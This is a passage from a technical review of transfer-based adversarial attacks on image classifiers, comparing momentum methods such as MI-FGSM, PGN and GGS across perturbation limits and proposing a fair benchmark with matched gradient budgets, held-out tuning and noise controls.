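Few results exist at smaller perturbation limits, but they are fairly encouraging for momentum. In the GNP experiments by Wu and colleagues, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both used 100 gradients, and momentum raised the success rate by 14.3 points at 16/255, 11.0 at 8/255 and 5.2 at 4/255. The absolute gain shrinks because both attacks succeed less often, but the relative gain grows from 30% to 44%. In the Zhao comparison, pre-gradient momentum's lead over MI-FGSM on convolutional networks hardly changed between 16/255 and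 8/255. There seem to be no matched comparisons at 4/255 for neighbourhood sampling and flatness-seeking attacks.

The ranking can change more for targeted attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which ran for many more than ten steps, pre-gradient momentum eventually reached a targeted success rate of 9.4%, while MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM stayed below 3%. GGS clearly beat PGN in Niu and colleagues' targeted tests while using half as many gradients, but those tests ran for only ten steps, which is very few for a targeted attack. RAP also improved targeted success, but it had a much larger budget than its base attacks.

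Combining the first two controls would be too strict to compare most attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that nearly all the attacks they tested had a targeted success rate close to zero at 4/255. They keep that combination as a stress test and recommend 16/255 for ordinary targeted comparisons.

Their own results suggest that the update rule may matter less than the choice of surrogate. They attacked purifiers, defences that clean an image before classifying it, with a fairly simple iterative attack whose surrogate included another purifier. Average success on the victims was 80.4% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The surrogate and victims shared the same classifier behind the purifier, which made transfer easier than between separate systems. But the attack used no special techniques for improving transfer, and it succeeded more often than most of them do at four times that limit.

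### A fair test

The most useful baseline would be MI-FGSM with each gradient replaced by an average over *N* noisy copies of the current image:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x J(x_t + u_i,\, y), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\bar g_t}{\|\bar g_t\|_1}$$

The noise *u*<sub>i</sub> is independent for every pixel value and uniform between −*r* and *r*. The attack then takes the usual sign step. It has no delayed correction, flatness penalty or guided sampling, so anything a more elaborate attack gains over it at the same cost must come from those additions. With ten steps, these numbers of copies would match the attacks' budgets:

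| Attack to test | Gradient evaluations | Noisy copies per step for MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| GNP or IE-FGSM | 20 | 2 |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 11 |
| NCS or GGS | 200 | 20 |
| VMI-FGSM or GRA | 210 | 21 |
| PGN | 400 | 40 |
| RAP | 3,400 | 340 |

The gradient count has to include preliminary runs, inner steps and every transformed copy. For example, an attack that uses five scaled copies at each of 20 neighbours computes 100 gradients per step, or 1,000 over ten steps, so MI-FGSM should get 100 noisy copies per step to use the same number of gradients.

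Splitting a gradient budget over ten steps may not be best. With 200 gradients, an attack could take 10 steps with 20 copies each, 20 steps with 10 copies or 40 steps with 5. Evaluators should tune this split, the step size and the sampling radius separately for each attack. Otherwise they could repeat the mistake of comparing MI-FGSM with I-FGSM at a setting that suits only one of them. Testing several total budgets would also show whether an attack is better at every budget or only at large ones.

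The tuning should use separate images and victims from the test. Li and colleagues did part of this in TA-Bench, where they tuned most attacks on 500 images kept out of the test and later checked the results on 15 victims not used for tuning. Since an attacker wouldn't know the victim's architecture, the surrogates and victims should include both convolutional networks and transformers. Each victim should use its usual input preprocessing.

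Testing untargeted attacks at perturbation limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would show whether a gain depends on large perturbations. The results should include the average perturbation size as well as the limit. A simple control for general damage is to shift every pixel up or down at random by the full limit. If that fools a victim model on 15% of images, much of an attack's 20% success rate probably comes from general damage rather than a weakness the models share.

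With 5,000 images that every model classifies correctly, sampling error would be about ±1.4 percentage points at a success rate near 50%. Attacks that sample at random also need several runs with different seeds. This setup should be enough to detect most of the larger gains in this field, but not the one- or two-point gains of many step-size rules on a single victim model.

Targeted attacks need separate gradient budgets because they usually run for 300 steps. MI-FGSM would use 300 gradients at one per step, or 6,000 with 20 noisy copies per step. Comparing 300-step MI-FGSM with a 20-neighbour attack that stops after ten steps would mostly measure which attack ran long enough to fool the surrogate.
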